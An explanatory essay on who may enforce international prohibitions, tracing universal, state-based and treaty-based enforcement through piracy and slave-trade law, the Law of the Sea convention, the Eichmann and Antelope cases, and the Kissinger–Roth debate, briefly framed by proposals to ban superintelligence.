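# Who May Enforce an International Prohibition: Any State, or Only the States Affected

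## Who may punish a crime that crosses borders

International law prohibits some conduct by anyone, anywhere. Piracy and the slave trade are the oldest examples, and genocide and torture came later. There is no world police force, so states enforce these prohibitions. The law has to settle whether every state may do so, only states with a direct link to the offence, or only states to which others have granted the power by treaty. Lawyers have argued about this for centuries, mostly in relation to ships. The question has come up again with proposals for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

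When the captain of a Dutch frigate has good reason to suspect a crime aboard a Panamanian freighter on the high seas, the part of the ocean outside every country's waters, what she may do depends on the crime. If it is piracy, the captain may seize the ship, arrest the crew and bring them before a court in Rotterdam, even if the crew and their victims have no connection to the Netherlands. If the freighter is carrying slaves, she may board and inspect it, but the main treaty gives her no authority to arrest anyone, and punishing the crew is Panama's responsibility. If the cargo is cocaine, she may not board unless Panama agrees.

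These rules come from the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982). Some states have never joined it, but the textbook chapter *Maritime Transit and the Regime of the High Seas* treats the convention's part on the high seas as the definitive statement of the law for most purposes.

### Grounds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make rules for conduct, to try people for breaking them, and to carry out arrests and seizures. A state usually needs some link to an offence before it has any. The International Law Commission, the body of jurists that codifies international law for the United Nations (2006), listed the links that states rely on:

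- Territory. Dutch courts try a Belgian who robs a shop in Utrecht. The ground stretches to a crime that begins abroad and ends at home, such as a shot across a border.
- The offender's nationality. Dutch courts try a Dutch citizen for a killing in Peru. Ships, aircraft and companies have nationalities too.
- The victim's nationality. Dutch courts try a Peruvian who killed a Dutch tourist in Lima.
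- Protection of the state's own security. Dutch courts try a foreigner who forged Dutch passports in a workshop abroad.
- Effects. Foreign firms meet abroad and fix a price that Dutch buyers then pay.

Territory and the offender's nationality are long-settled grounds for jurisdiction. States have disagreed over the other grounds, and much of the disagreement has been about jurisdiction based on effects, since conduct almost anywhere can affect a large economy. The United States has used this ground to apply its competition law to foreign firms. When Congress passed a sanctions act on Cuba in 1996 that reached companies in third countries, several states responded with laws to shield their own companies from it.

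Universal jurisdiction lets any state try an offence without having any link to it, so the place, the offender and the victim may all be foreign. The Commission left it out of its study, reasoning that a state using it acts for the international community and not in its own interest alone. Which offences qualify is not entirely settled. The American Law Institute's list, which H2O's *Universality Principle* reprints in an online casebook, includes piracy, the slave trade, torture, genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and some terrorist acts. A US federal appeals court noted in 2021 in *United States v. Aybar-Ulloa* that drug trafficking does not qualify.

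### Punishing, seizing and using force

The grounds above determine who may try the accused, but not who may go and capture them. That depends on three separate powers, and a state can hold one without the others. The power to punish lets a state try an offender. The power to seize lets it stop and take a ship or an asset outside any state's territory. The power to use force lets it act by force inside another state.

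The legal line between trying people at home and acting abroad owes much to a collision. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* ran into a Turkish collier on the high seas, Turkish sailors died, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer once the *Lotus* had reached Istanbul. France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, ruled in 1927 that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. At home a state is much freer, and the court left it wide discretion to try people for what they did elsewhere. (States have since taken collisions themselves out of that discretion. Article 97 of the Law of the Sea convention reserves such prosecutions for the flag state, which is the state that has the ship on its register, and for the accused's own state.)

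Israel's claim to try Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, gave it no right to enter Argentina and take him. Kamminga (2020) explains that a state has full sovereign powers within its own territory, so another state that exercises jurisdiction there risks infringing them. Israeli agents captured Eichmann in Argentina in 1960 and took him to Jerusalem. The United Nations commission recounts that the Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation to Argentina, and the two governments settled the dispute. The trial went ahead in 1961. Bombing a building abroad falls under the same power as the kidnapping, but it is governed by the law on the use of force, a separate and stricter body of rules.

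### What the Law of the Sea convention allows

The high seas are outside every state's territory, but a ship there is still subject to the jurisdiction of its flag state. Under Article 92 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, that jurisdiction is exclusive unless the convention or another treaty expressly provides otherwise. If another state has clear grounds to think a flag state is neglecting its ships, it can ordinarily do no more than report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate.

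Piracy is the main exception. Article 105 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets any state seize a pirate ship on the high seas and arrest the people on board, and that state's courts may decide the penalties, even if the state has no link to the offence. Only warships, military aircraft and clearly marked government craft may make the seizure, and a state that seizes a ship without adequate grounds is liable to the flag state for the damage.

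Article 101 also defines the offence narrowly. It confines piracy mainly to violence, detention or plunder for private ends, by the people on a private ship against another ship, in a place outside any state's jurisdiction. The words "private ends" matter a good deal, since every state may act against pirates partly because no state backs them. Governments used to license privateers, private ships that raided enemy trade and kept most of the takings, and the licence separated a privateer from a pirate. Alcaide Fernández (2012), in *Hostes humani generis*, describes how thin the difference was in practice, since Elizabeth I outlawed pirates while authorising privateers against Spanish trade. European powers renounced privateering only in 1856.

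The right of visit is a lesser power than seizure. It allows a warship to stop and board a foreign ship to check its identity or cargo. Article 110 gives this right to any warship with reasonable ground to suspect that a ship is engaged in piracy or slave trading, has no nationality, or secretly shares the warship's nationality. The warship sends a boat under an officer to check the papers, and the officer may search further if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owners get compensation for any loss. The article does not mention drugs. It also does not allow warships to board foreign warships or ships on non-commercial government service, so they could not use this right to stop a government from moving slaves in its own naval vessels.

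| Suspected offence | May a foreign warship board? | May it seize the ship and arrest the crew? | Who may try the crew under the convention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piracy | Yes | Yes | Any state that makes the seizure |
| Slave transport | Yes | No | The flag state |
| Unauthorised radio or television broadcasting | Only if its state has a link that Article 109 lists | Yes, on the same condition | The flag state, the offender's own state, and any state that receives the broadcast or suffers interference from it |
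| Drug smuggling | Only with the flag state's agreement | Only with the flag state's agreement | The flag state |

Slave transport is the exception in the table. Article 99 obliges each state to prevent and punish it on ships flying its own flag, but the convention doesn't give other states the powers over slavers that Article 105 gives them over pirates. If the frigate's boarding party finds forty people locked in the hold, Article 99 immediately frees any who take refuge on the frigate, as it would on any ship. The convention has no rule on whether the boarding party may lead them off. It leaves punishing the crew to Panama. The frigate's captain can report what she saw to Panama and hope for a prosecution, but if officials there are indifferent or bribed by the traders, the crew can sail on and take on more slaves.

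Other law may go further than this text. If the American Law Institute is right to count the slave trade among the universal offences, a slave trader who later lands in Rotterdam could stand trial there, even though the Dutch navy had no right to arrest him on his own ship. Article 110 also allows other treaties to grant wider powers, and Britain relied on a network of such treaties against slavers in the nineteenth century.

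### Why pirates and not slavers

The traditional reason for singling out pirates is that the pirate is *hostis humani generis*, "enemy of all mankind". Writers often credit the phrase to Cicero, but in *On Duties* he called the pirate *communis hostis omnium*, the common enemy of all, when arguing that a man who swears to pay pirates a ransom need not pay it. De Wilde (2018), in *Enemy of All Humanity*, finds the wording with "mankind" in Pope Gregory the Great, who died in 604 and used it of the devil. By the seventeenth century the English jurist Edward Coke was applying it to pirates, in a line that the blog Swordplay & Swashbucklers (2017) quotes. In the eighteenth century William Blackstone argued that because the pirate has declared war on all mankind, all mankind must declare war on him.

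The phrase "enemy of all humanity" has very little legal effect, and Alcaide Fernández found no trace of it in treaties. Luban (2018), in *The Enemy of All Humanity*, gives a plainer explanation of why any state may punish pirates, the one that law books usually give. A robber on land is always in some state's territory, and that state can deal with him. The high seas are a commons, so whoever can catch the pirate should. Luban thinks this explains universal jurisdiction over pirates, but not the idea that they are worse than other robbers.

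Neither explanation distinguishes piracy from the slave trade. Slave ships on the high seas are on the same commons, and few people would now call slave trading the lesser crime. A better guess is that slave ships flew the flags of states that did not want foreign navies searching their shipping. The argument at a 1956 conference in Geneva, where delegates were drafting a new convention on slavery, supports this. *The Relation Between the Articles Concerning the Law of the Sea* (1958), a memorandum by the United Nations Secretariat, records that argument.

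The draft would have let warships of the member states visit, search and seize suspected slave ships, as they could pirate ships, within a zone covering the Red Sea, the Persian Gulf and part of the Indian Ocean. Any member state could capture a ship, but the crew would normally go to their own state for trial. Opponents replied that such searches would infringe sovereignty and freedom of navigation, and that states could abuse them badly enough to endanger peace. They also resented the zone because it implied that the countries around it tolerated slavery. Supporters answered that small boats slipped past even vigilant port officials, so if passing warships could not check them, probably nobody would. They added that searches do not infringe the sovereignty of a state that has agreed to them by treaty, and that the right to seize pirates had led to no abuses.

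Navies seldom use this power, which weakens that last point because they have few chances to misuse it. Piracy was so minor a problem between the wars that the League of Nations dropped its attempt at a treaty on it. Alcaide Fernández also observes that it is hard to find a piracy case that one of the usual grounds for jurisdiction would not have covered.

Belgium, France, Turkey and the United Kingdom then proposed a compromise that would have let states visit and search vessels under 500 tons, with no zone or right of seizure, and left everything after the search to the flag state. They withdrew it for lack of support. The conference adopted a text, first proposed by Egypt, India and the Soviet Union, under which each state polices ships flying its own flag. The *Convention on the High Seas* (1958) put the same duty on flag states, and Article 99 of the 1982 convention repeats it almost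 word for word. The 1982 convention's rules on boarding, however, are close to the withdrawn compromise, but without the tonnage limit.

### Three positions

Most disputes about enforcing an international prohibition are over which of three arrangements to use. Under universal enforcement, every state may act against the forbidden activity on its own judgment, as every navy may against pirates. Under state-based enforcement, only states linked to the offence by territory, nationality, ship registration or direct injury may act, much as Article 109 provides for broadcasting. Under treaty-based enforcement, states agree in advance that named other states may search, seize or try on stated conditions, as the 1956 draft proposed.

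Allowing every state to act leaves offenders few places to hide, but it also gives states with strong navies many pretexts for stopping a rival's ships. The label "enemy of all" can become such a pretext. De Wilde points out that Cicero used it against Mark Antony, a political opponent, and argues that it has repeatedly served to strip people of legal protection. Luban admits the danger and would keep the phrase for use in fair trials only. Leaving enforcement to the affected states removes most of the pretexts, but a government that profits from the activity can then protect it by doing nothing. A treaty can limit both risks among the states that join, but it gives them no new power over the ships of a state that stays out.

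## The case for letting any state punish

The classic argument for letting every state punish comes from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who made it in *On Punishments* (1625), a chapter of his *On the Law of War and Peace*. He reasoned from the law of nature, the rules of right and wrong that people can discover by reason and that bind them before any government exists. Under this law, if a man robs a traveller in a place without courts, the traveller or anyone else may punish him, because it is natural for people to help one another. People later appointed judges and gave up most of this liberty, since victims tend to misjudge what their injuries deserve. Grotius thought rulers kept it because they have no judge above them, and so could punish gross violations of the law of nature even when the victims were strangers.

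Grotius thought it an advantage that an outside ruler had no link to the crime. A ruler avenging his own injury is likely to punish too harshly, and the ancients praised their heroes for avenging other people's wrongs. But he held that nobody may punish a crime of which he is equally guilty. Under that rule, a king whose own ships carried slaves could not hang a foreign slaver. He also warned that wars of punishment are suspect unless the wrongs are clear and enormous. Since he was writing about wars, he was claiming the power to use force as well as the power to punish, whereas modern universalists mostly ask for trials.

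Spanish theologians such as Francisco de Vitoria and Luis de Molina held that a ruler may punish only people who have injured him or his subjects, or who are under his jurisdiction. Grotius answered that states at war punish enemies over whom they have no jurisdiction, and that all nations accept this. But an enemy in a just war has usually injured the state that punishes him, and the theologians already allowed punishment in that case, which weakens Grotius's answer.

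Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist whose *Law of Nations* appeared in 1758, sided with the theologians. In its second part, *Of a Nation Considered in Its Relation to Others*, he called Grotius's right to punish strangers' wrongs "an odd kind of right". He argued that people punish to keep themselves safe, so they may punish only those who have injured them. A wider right would give ambitious rulers pretexts, he wrote, and he pointed to the Europeans who had conquered American peoples while claiming to civilise them. Grotius was not disinterested either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hugo Grotius (1583—1645)*, he took his 1609 pamphlet *The Free Sea* from the manuscript where he had worked out his view of punishment, and the pamphlet served Dutch merchants and politicians who wanted access to overseas trade routes.

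Even so, Vattel let every state punish some offenders, in a passage that the District Court of Jerusalem quoted two centuries later in its *Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann*. He wrote that professional poisoners, assassins and arsonists attack all nations by destroying the foundations of everyone's safety, so any state that catches them may put them to death, as the first captor does with pirates. He thought a state should hand them over if the ruler of the country where they committed their crimes asked for them, since that ruler had the greatest interest in punishing them. Vattel accepted the premise of Grotius's opponents that only the injured may punish, but he reached the same conclusion as Grotius about pirates because he thought they injure everyone.

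### The Eichmann judgments

The Jerusalem court needed an argument of this kind because the usual grounds for jurisdiction fitted the case badly. Eichmann was a foreigner, he had organised the killing in Europe, and Israel did not exist at the time. The judges held that his crimes "struck at the whole of mankind and shocked the conscience of nations" (quoted in the ABA Journal's *Adolf Eichmann is convicted for his role in the 'Final Solution'*) and that every state could try them.

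The District Court concluded that jurisdiction over genocide must be universal. It relied on a 1946 resolution in which the UN General Assembly unanimously declared genocide a crime under international law, and on a 1951 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice said that the principles behind the Genocide Convention bind even states that never joined it.

Article 6 of the Genocide Convention was a serious obstacle because it provides for trial in the state where the genocide took place or before an international court, and mentions no other court. The judges replied that the convention confirms that genocide was already a crime under custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding, and also creates new duties for its members. They held that Article 6 is one of those new duties, so it covers only later crimes. This means Article 6 did not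 bar the trial, but it doesn't explain why any state may try a crime because everyone condemns it.

Eichmann's lawyer, Robert Servatius, argued on appeal that only Germany could punish him. In the *Eichmann Appeals Judgement* (1962), the Supreme Court of Israel relied on the *Lotus* case to reply that no rule of international law stopped Israel from applying its criminal law to acts abroad. This argument does not depend on how serious the crime was, so taken alone it would also let Israel try an ordinary theft committed in Germany. But the court also held that the universal character of Eichmann's crimes gives each state the power to punish them, according to the summary in the International Crimes Database's *Attorney General v. Adolf Eichmann*.

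The Eichmann case only partly supports letting any state punish. The District Court gave a second ground for its jurisdiction, the right of a victim people to try those who attack its existence, and many lawyers think the court's jurisdiction rested more on this ground. Israel's tie to the victims gave it a reason to pursue Eichmann that Norway or Peru lacked.

### Two rationales

Universalists usually give two reasons, often together, for letting any state punish. The first is the wickedness of the act, which is supposed to wrong everyone. The second is a gap in enforcement, because either no state governs the place where the act happens or the state that does will not deal with it.

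Grotius relied on the gap in enforcement when he wrote that the natural liberty to punish survives at sea, where there are no courts. He gave the example of Julius Caesar, who was still a private citizen when pirates captured him. After paying his ransom, Caesar asked the Roman governor to act against them. The governor ignored him, so Caesar fitted out some ships, defeated the pirates and had them crucified. The story includes both kinds of gap, since the sea had no courts and the governor would not do his job. A paper for the African Union's Assembly adds that states regarded pirates as stateless, so no law would have applied to them unless any state could punish them.

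The two reasons for letting any state punish, a crime's wickedness and a gap in enforcement, apply to different crimes. A man who robs a yacht on the high seas is no worse than one who robs a house, and the legal scholar Eugene Kontorovich has argued that states never singled out piracy for its wickedness. A serial killer awaiting trial in Utrecht is far worse than most pirates, but Dutch courts are already dealing with him, so Brazil doesn't need to. When a government massacres its own citizens at home, the crime is extremely wicked, but the territory has a government, so the only gap in enforcement is that government's refusal to punish itself.

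Foreign courts have a harder time filling the gap when a government has chosen not to prosecute its torturers than when a crime happens at sea, where nobody governs and a foreign trial overrules no one. Trying the torturers abroad rejects their government's decision, and somebody has to judge that the government refused to prosecute and didn't, say, lack evidence.

Existing law does not follow either reason consistently. If a freighter carries cocaine and its flag state does nothing, there is a clear gap in enforcement, yet other navies may not board without permission. *The Princeton Principles on Universal Jurisdiction* (2001) is the best-known attempt to list the crimes any state may punish. The Princeton Project on Universal Jurisdiction brought scholars and jurists together at Princeton University, and they settled on piracy, slavery, war crimes, crimes against peace, crimes against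 humanity, genocide and torture. They also considered apartheid, terrorism and drug crimes but left them off, though they kept the list open. They put piracy first because of its history and did not try to rank the rest by gravity.

### The refuge argument

The practical case for universal enforcement rests on the gap. It runs like this, for an activity that most states have banned but only linked states may punish:

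1. An offender has links to only a few states, and he can often choose them. A shipowner picks a flag.
2. If the state he picks will not act, perhaps because it takes a share of the profits, the others have no authority over him.
3. More offenders move there. States that still enforce the ban lose the business, and the activity carries on.
4. Those states see little point in continuing to pay for enforcement, and the ban fails everywhere.

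If any state may punish, a state that is unwilling to prosecute offenders can no longer protect them once they leave its territory. Mary Robinson, then the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote in her foreword to the Princeton Principles on Universal Jurisdiction that the states where serious abuses happen often fail to investigate or prosecute them. She considered universal jurisdiction a crucial way around that failure.

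Even a few states willing to prosecute can put a traveling offender at risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general's own government protects him but one in five of the other states would put him on trial. If he visits five of those other states, chosen at random, the chance that at least one would try him is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about two in three. Real generals can lower this risk by choosing their destinations carefully and staying with allies, but the threat at least limits where they can travel safely.

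A government can also shield suspects by giving them a sham trial or an amnesty, or by letting the time limit for prosecution expire. Under the Princeton Principles, a sham trial does not prevent a real one elsewhere, an amnesty that breaks a state's international obligations does not bind foreign courts, and no time limit applies. High office is no defence either, though the commentary accepts that national courts cannot try serving heads of state and accredited diplomats until they leave their posts. Amnesty International's *Universal jurisdiction* likewise holds that laws and decisions designed to shield suspects cannot bind courts in other countries.

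The argument is strongest where the prohibited activity can move. A slave trader who can no longer sail under one state's flag can switch to another's, so a single lax state may keep the whole trade going. Massacres don't move in this way, because a government kills people within its reach. A state that shelters the perpetrators protects them after the killing, and a foreign trial can prevent the killing only if fear of it deters them in advance.

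Even then, a court needs the accused in front of it. The Princeton principles require a suspect's presence for trial, although a state may investigate and request extradition while he is elsewhere. Eichmann lived in Argentina for years, and Israel could try him only after its agents illegally abducted him. Amnesty International's *Eichmann Supreme Court Judgment* (2012) lists the abduction and the death penalty as the only two aspects of the case that have not stood the test of time. Without abductions, a universal power to punish cannot be used against anyone who stays in a state that protects him. Stopping a prohibited activity there would require the power to use force, which is a much larger power to give every state.

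### Whether wickedness is enough

Even if genocide is everyone's concern, as most people would accept, it doesn't follow that every state may punish it. A murder in Lima may horrify people in Oslo without giving Norwegian courts any authority over it, and a worse murder would not obviously change that. The African Union paper makes the same point about duties that a state owes to all other states, such as the duty not to commit genocide. Every state has a legal interest in seeing those duties kept, but a breach does not by itself create universal jurisdiction.

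One of the universalists' answers, which the African Union paper itself mentions, draws on a kind of Roman lawsuit that any member of the public could bring to defend the public interest, whether or not he had suffered personally. The comparison is useful, but the Roman plaintiff went to a court that already had authority over both sides, while a state trying a foreigner under universal jurisdiction provides both the prosecutor and the court.

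A better answer is that the crime is too wicked to go unpunished, and that a state with no link to it may step in because the states that do have a link have failed to act.

 

Willard Cowles, whose 1945 article on war crimes the District Court quoted, came close to this combination. He wrote that any state holding a war criminal may punish him, particularly where he would otherwise escape punishment. The Princeton definition is broader, since it bases jurisdiction solely on the nature of the crime, whether or not anyone else has failed to act. Almost all of its drafters nevertheless thought that, when states have competing claims, the state where the crime happened should come first, but they settled on a list of factors to weigh, with no fixed order of priority.

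### Who would pay for the trials

The disinterest that Grotius admired in outside states also gives them little reason to act. A trial for crimes committed abroad means flying in witnesses, hiring interpreters and angering the accused's government. The state that holds the trial bears these burdens, while any deterrence benefits everyone. If a trial cost €10 million and prevented €500 million of harm, spread evenly over the 193 members of the United Nations, each would gain about €2.6 million. No state would hold the trial out of self-interest, even though the total benefit would be fifty times the cost.

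Supporters of universal jurisdiction can reply that one willing state is enough, and that states do not act only for gain. A state may prosecute because victims have settled there, or because its prosecutors are free to ignore the foreign ministry. Amnesty International wants prosecutors to investigate without political interference and without waiting for victims to complain. But the states most willing to prosecute will often have some link to the crime, as Israel did, and so may not need universal jurisdiction.

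The stronger reply is to turn the right into a duty. Alcaide Fernández recounts in *Hostes humani generis* that states were long free to leave pirates and slavers unpunished. Under a duty to prosecute or extradite, the state where a suspect is found must either try him or send him to a state that will. This settles which state has to act, and a government that does not want the expense of a trial can extradite him to a more willing one. The Princeton principles call on states to honour such duties where they already have them, mostly under treaties. Suspects can still find refuge in a state that has not joined the treaty or in a member that ignores it.

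Lord Browne-Wilkinson, a senior British judge and the only Princeton participant who refused to join the final text, supported trials of foreigners only if their own state had agreed in advance to such jurisdiction, as members of the convention against torture have. If states could hold trials without that agreement, he expected governments hostile to the West to seize its officials and soldiers for show trials, and Western zealots to prosecute Islamic extremists. He thought the accused's state would be more likely to use force than to stand by. The other participants relied on fair-trial standards and on the right to refuse extradition to a state planning a sham trial. Those rules can guide a conscientious court, but they don't protect someone already held by a government that intends to abuse its power.

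## The case for leaving enforcement to the states affected

Under state-based enforcement, only states with a link to an offence may act against it, however bad the offence is. Two judges gave the classic statements of this view in cases about captured slave ships. Both thought the slave trade was wrong but concluded that one nation's navy may not police another nation's slavers in peacetime.

### Le Louis

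*Le Louis*, decided by the High Court of Admiralty in 1817, concerned a French ship that left Martinique for the African coast in January 1816. Six weeks later a British cutter caught her off what is now Liberia. Her crew resisted the search and, by the British account, killed eight of the cutter's men. She had no slaves aboard yet, but the captors alleged that she had bargained for twelve, and they pointed to her irons and her large stores of water and beans. A British court in Sierra Leone condemned the ship, taking her from her owners and awarding her to the Crown. The owners appealed to London.

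The Crown's lawyers argued that France had already abolished the slave trade, citing a treaty of November 1815 and a declaration by the French minister Talleyrand. They added that owners with blood on their hands should not get a court's help to recover their property. According to the research project Securing Europe, Fighting its enemies, Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, went further and tried to argue that slave traders were enemies of humanity, as pirates were. This would have let any state prosecute them.

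The judge, Sir William Scott (later Lord Stowell), ordered the ship's return. Chief Justice John Marshall summarised Scott's reasoning for the US Supreme Court in *The Antelope* (1825). Navies may search foreign merchant ships in wartime, but in peacetime they may search only for pirates. Slave traders are not pirates, because they do not renounce every country and rob ships indiscriminately. The slave trade did not break the law of nations either, because a court has to find that law in treaties and the long practice of states, and states had long practised the trade. Britain could therefore search French ships only if France agreed by treaty, and France had refused. Scott said that even if a captor brought in a French ship full of slaves, the court should give her back and "leave the foreigner to the justice of his own country."

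Scott found no proof that French law had banned the slave trade, but his ruling on searches did not depend on that. Marshall read Scott's reasoning as going far towards requiring British courts to return a wrongly seized slave ship even if its own country had banned the trade. Earlier, British courts had condemned an American slave ship, the *Amedie*, because American law forbade the trade, and returned a Swedish one, the *Diana*, because Swedish law allowed it. That rule in effect let British warships enforce other countries' bans. After *Le Louis*, they could not do so in peacetime without permission.

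### The Antelope

The American case began with a privateer that held a Venezuelan commission. According to CasebriefsCo's *The Antelope*, the ship entered Baltimore, secretly took on thirty or forty men and sailed for Africa under a new name and flag. Its mostly American crew robbed an American slaver, several Portuguese ones and a Spanish ship called the *Antelope*, taking Africans from all of them. American officers later seized the *Antelope* off Florida with 280 Africans aboard, according to Wiki Law School's *The Antelope*. The Spanish and Portuguese vice-consuls claimed the Africans as their citizens' property, while the US government argued for the Africans' freedom.

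Marshall accepted that the slave trade violated the law of nature, since everyone has a natural right to the fruits of his own labour. But he thought a judge had to apply the law that nations had actually agreed to. The colonial powers had all traded in slaves for nearly two centuries without objection, so each had an equal right to do it. He wrote that "Russia and Geneva have equal rights", so no nation can make rules for another. A right that all nations hold by common consent can be taken from a nation only if it agrees. Britain and the United States could therefore give up the slave trade only for their own people, not for Spain's.

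Marshall concluded that slave trading was not piracy under the law of nations. A legislature could call it piracy, but the statute would apply only within that legislature's authority. He added that an American warship could not bring in a foreign slave ship even if that ship's country had banned the trade, because "The courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The court upheld only part of the foreign claims, but some of the Africans remained slaves as a result.

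No state now claims a right to trade in slaves, so Marshall's argument from consent no longer protects slave traders. His rule about penal laws is more durable because it holds even when every country condemns the crime. The Law of the Sea convention still follows a similar rule, which lets a warship's officers board a foreign slave ship but does not authorize them to arrest the crew.

The argument from equality also has practical force. A rule that let every state search slave ships would have given Russia and Geneva the same legal right, but Geneva had no navy. In 1825 such a rule would mostly have meant British warships stopping other countries' ships and British judges deciding whether the stops were lawful. Leaving each country to police its own ships protected Geneva as much as Russia.

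The weakness of this argument is that only governments' consent counted, and the 280 people on the *Antelope* had agreed to nothing. Marshall noticed part of the problem when he wrote that African custom still made slaves of prisoners of war and asked whether nations that had given up this custom could keep buying its victims, but he left that question to moralists.

### Privateers and pirates

Both judges accepted that any navy could seize pirates. Anyone defending their position has to explain why that power should not extend to people who do worse things. Eugene Kontorovich replies in *The Piracy Analogy* that states did not single out pirates for their wickedness.

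Kontorovich's main evidence is privateering, since only a government licence, called a letter of marque, separated a privateer from a pirate. Every maritime nation issued these licences and respected those of other nations. He argues that if states had considered robbery at sea an unspeakable evil, a licence could not have made it lawful. Nobody today would accept a licence to commit genocide as a defence, for example.

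This argument is weaker than it seems, because official permission for an act in war doesn't show that people thought lightly of it in peace. A soldier may lawfully kill an enemy in battle, yet people still regard murder as among the worst crimes. Kontorovich has better evidence in how earlier writers ranked crimes. They regarded piracy as robbery at sea, and they never ranked robbery among the worst crimes. They thought massacres and war crimes were much worse, but did not give every state the right to punish them. Vattel looks like an exception because he let every state punish poisoners and arsonists, but his reason was that they threatened everyone.

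Since the Second World War, courts have used piracy as a precedent for trying human rights offences under universal jurisdiction. Kontorovich thinks that precedent fails, but he allows that a different justification might succeed. States can agree to new rules, whatever their reasons were for the old rule on piracy.

### Six features of piracy

If wickedness did not set piracy apart, something else did. Kontorovich (2004), in *A Positive Theory of Universal Jurisdiction*, lists six features that made it possible for self-interested states to let others punish their citizens for it:

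1. Pirates were private robbers who had turned down their own state's protection. A privateer's licence was easy to get, and it typically cost about a tenth of the takings. A pirate paid his government nothing and competed with the raiders who did pay, so his government had little reason to defend him, and a foreign trial was unlikely to start a quarrel.
2. They worked on the high seas, where patrols were expensive and escape was easy. The usual grounds for jurisdiction still applied, since the ships, the robbers and the victims all had nationalities. What states lacked was police on the spot, so they gave up little by letting a foreign warship make the arrest.
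3. They did material damage to the ships, citizens and trade of many countries. A seafaring state could expect some benefit from a pirate's capture, whoever captured him.
4. Every nation treated piracy as a crime. No government had to watch a foreign court punish its citizens for something it allowed at home.
5. Every nation punished it in the same way. A trial in one country ruled out another trial elsewhere, so if penalties had differed, pirates would have looked for the mildest court and other states would have objected to the result.
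6. The law defined it narrowly and precisely. Foreign prosecutors had little room to stretch it to other offences or to use it against political enemies.

This list fits the outcome of *Le Louis* well. Slavers also worked on the high seas, but they sailed under flags that governments were willing to defend. Their victims were Africans, so the trade did little damage to European states' commerce. Some governments still allowed it, so there was no common condemnation or penalty. Genocide lacks the first feature on the list, because it usually involves a state, and trying that state's officials means confronting their government.

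The list has a weakness as an explanation because piracy was the only universal offence for centuries, and a single case cannot show which of its six features mattered. Kontorovich points out that other crimes, such as murder on the high seas, had some of these features without becoming universal. That is some evidence that the location alone was not enough, but it does not show that all six features were necessary, since a crime with five of them might have qualified if one had existed.

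The list also does not explain why a state would spend money on punishing pirates who had robbed only foreigners. Kontorovich thinks states hardly ever did. In his view, universal jurisdiction over pirates worked mainly as a rule of evidence. For example, an English court might try a crew that has robbed a dozen ships. Some of the ships were probably English, but the witnesses are dead or at sea. If any state may try pirates, the prosecution does not have to prove that any of the ships was English.

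Kontorovich reads the leading American cases similarly. In *United States v. Klintock* (1820), Marshall held that American courts could try a man who had seized a Danish ship, because pirates acknowledge no state's authority. But Klintock was an American citizen, so the court could have relied on his nationality. If Kontorovich is right about such cases, piracy mostly supports enforcement by states with a link to the crime, with a lower standard of proof for that link.

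### Courts as political weapons

Kontorovich's first feature became a political issue in 1998, when Britain detained Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, because a Spanish judge wanted to try him. Britain held him for more than sixteen months. In *The Pitfalls of Universal Jurisdiction* (2001), Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, criticized the precedent and warned that letting judges pursue foreign leaders unchecked risked replacing the tyranny of governments with a tyranny of judges.

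Kissinger agreed that people who commit war crimes should answer for them, but he objected to letting any magistrate anywhere decide who should answer, and when. Once a judge asks for extradition, the accused may spend years in detention while the courts argue about procedure, before he can dispute the charges themselves. An enemy can therefore do him a lot of harm without winning a case. Kissinger expected both sides in the Arab-Israeli conflict to pursue each other through foreign courts in this way. He also complained that prosecutors had gone after one unpopular right-wing figure while scores of East European communist leaders faced nothing similar.

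Kissinger cared most about countries trying to recover from a dictatorship. Spain had avoided mass trials after Franco's rule, and Kissinger believed this had helped its democracy, so he thought it odd that a Spanish judge should override Chile's attempt at reconciliation. *The Inefficiency of Universal Jurisdiction* (2007), which Global Policy Forum summarises, makes an economic version of this argument, that a deal becomes harder to strike as more states have a claim to prosecute. Suppose a dictator will step down only if he is safe from trial. His own country can promise not to try him, but it cannot promise for other states. If twenty other states could also try him, and each independently had a 95% chance of respecting the deal, all twenty would respect it only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). He might then decide to stay in power. Supporters of universal jurisdiction would answer that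 this is the sort of amnesty they want foreign courts to ignore.

Kissinger had a personal stake in the matter. Global Policy Forum reported that he had restricted his foreign travel because so many countries wanted him as a defendant or a witness. His main example, the Pinochet case, also fits poorly with the argument for leaving enforcement to the states affected. By his own account, the Spanish judge wanted to try Pinochet for crimes against Spaniards. Spain therefore had a link through the victims, and a rule that let every state with such a link act would not have kept Pinochet out of its courts.

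Roth (2001), in *The Case for International Justice*, answered Kissinger in the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Kenneth Roth, then head of the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, argued that tyrants commit atrocities when they expect to get away with them, and that they often use violence and intimidation to shut down prosecution at home. He wanted the United States to support international justice even if Americans sometimes came under scrutiny. Ferencz (2001), in *A Nuremberg Prosecutor's Response to Henry Kissinger*, also accused Kissinger of exaggerating the dangers.

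Both sides can cite Chile. Kissinger thought its Supreme Court had found the right solution in August 2000, when it removed Pinochet's immunity as a senator, which allowed him to be charged in Chile. But the court did this only months after he had returned from detention in Britain. Project Syndicate's *International Justice Supports National Justice* argues that foreign and international cases encourage countries to prosecute their own offenders. The timing in Chile fits that claim, but it cannot show whether the court would have acted without his detention in Britain.

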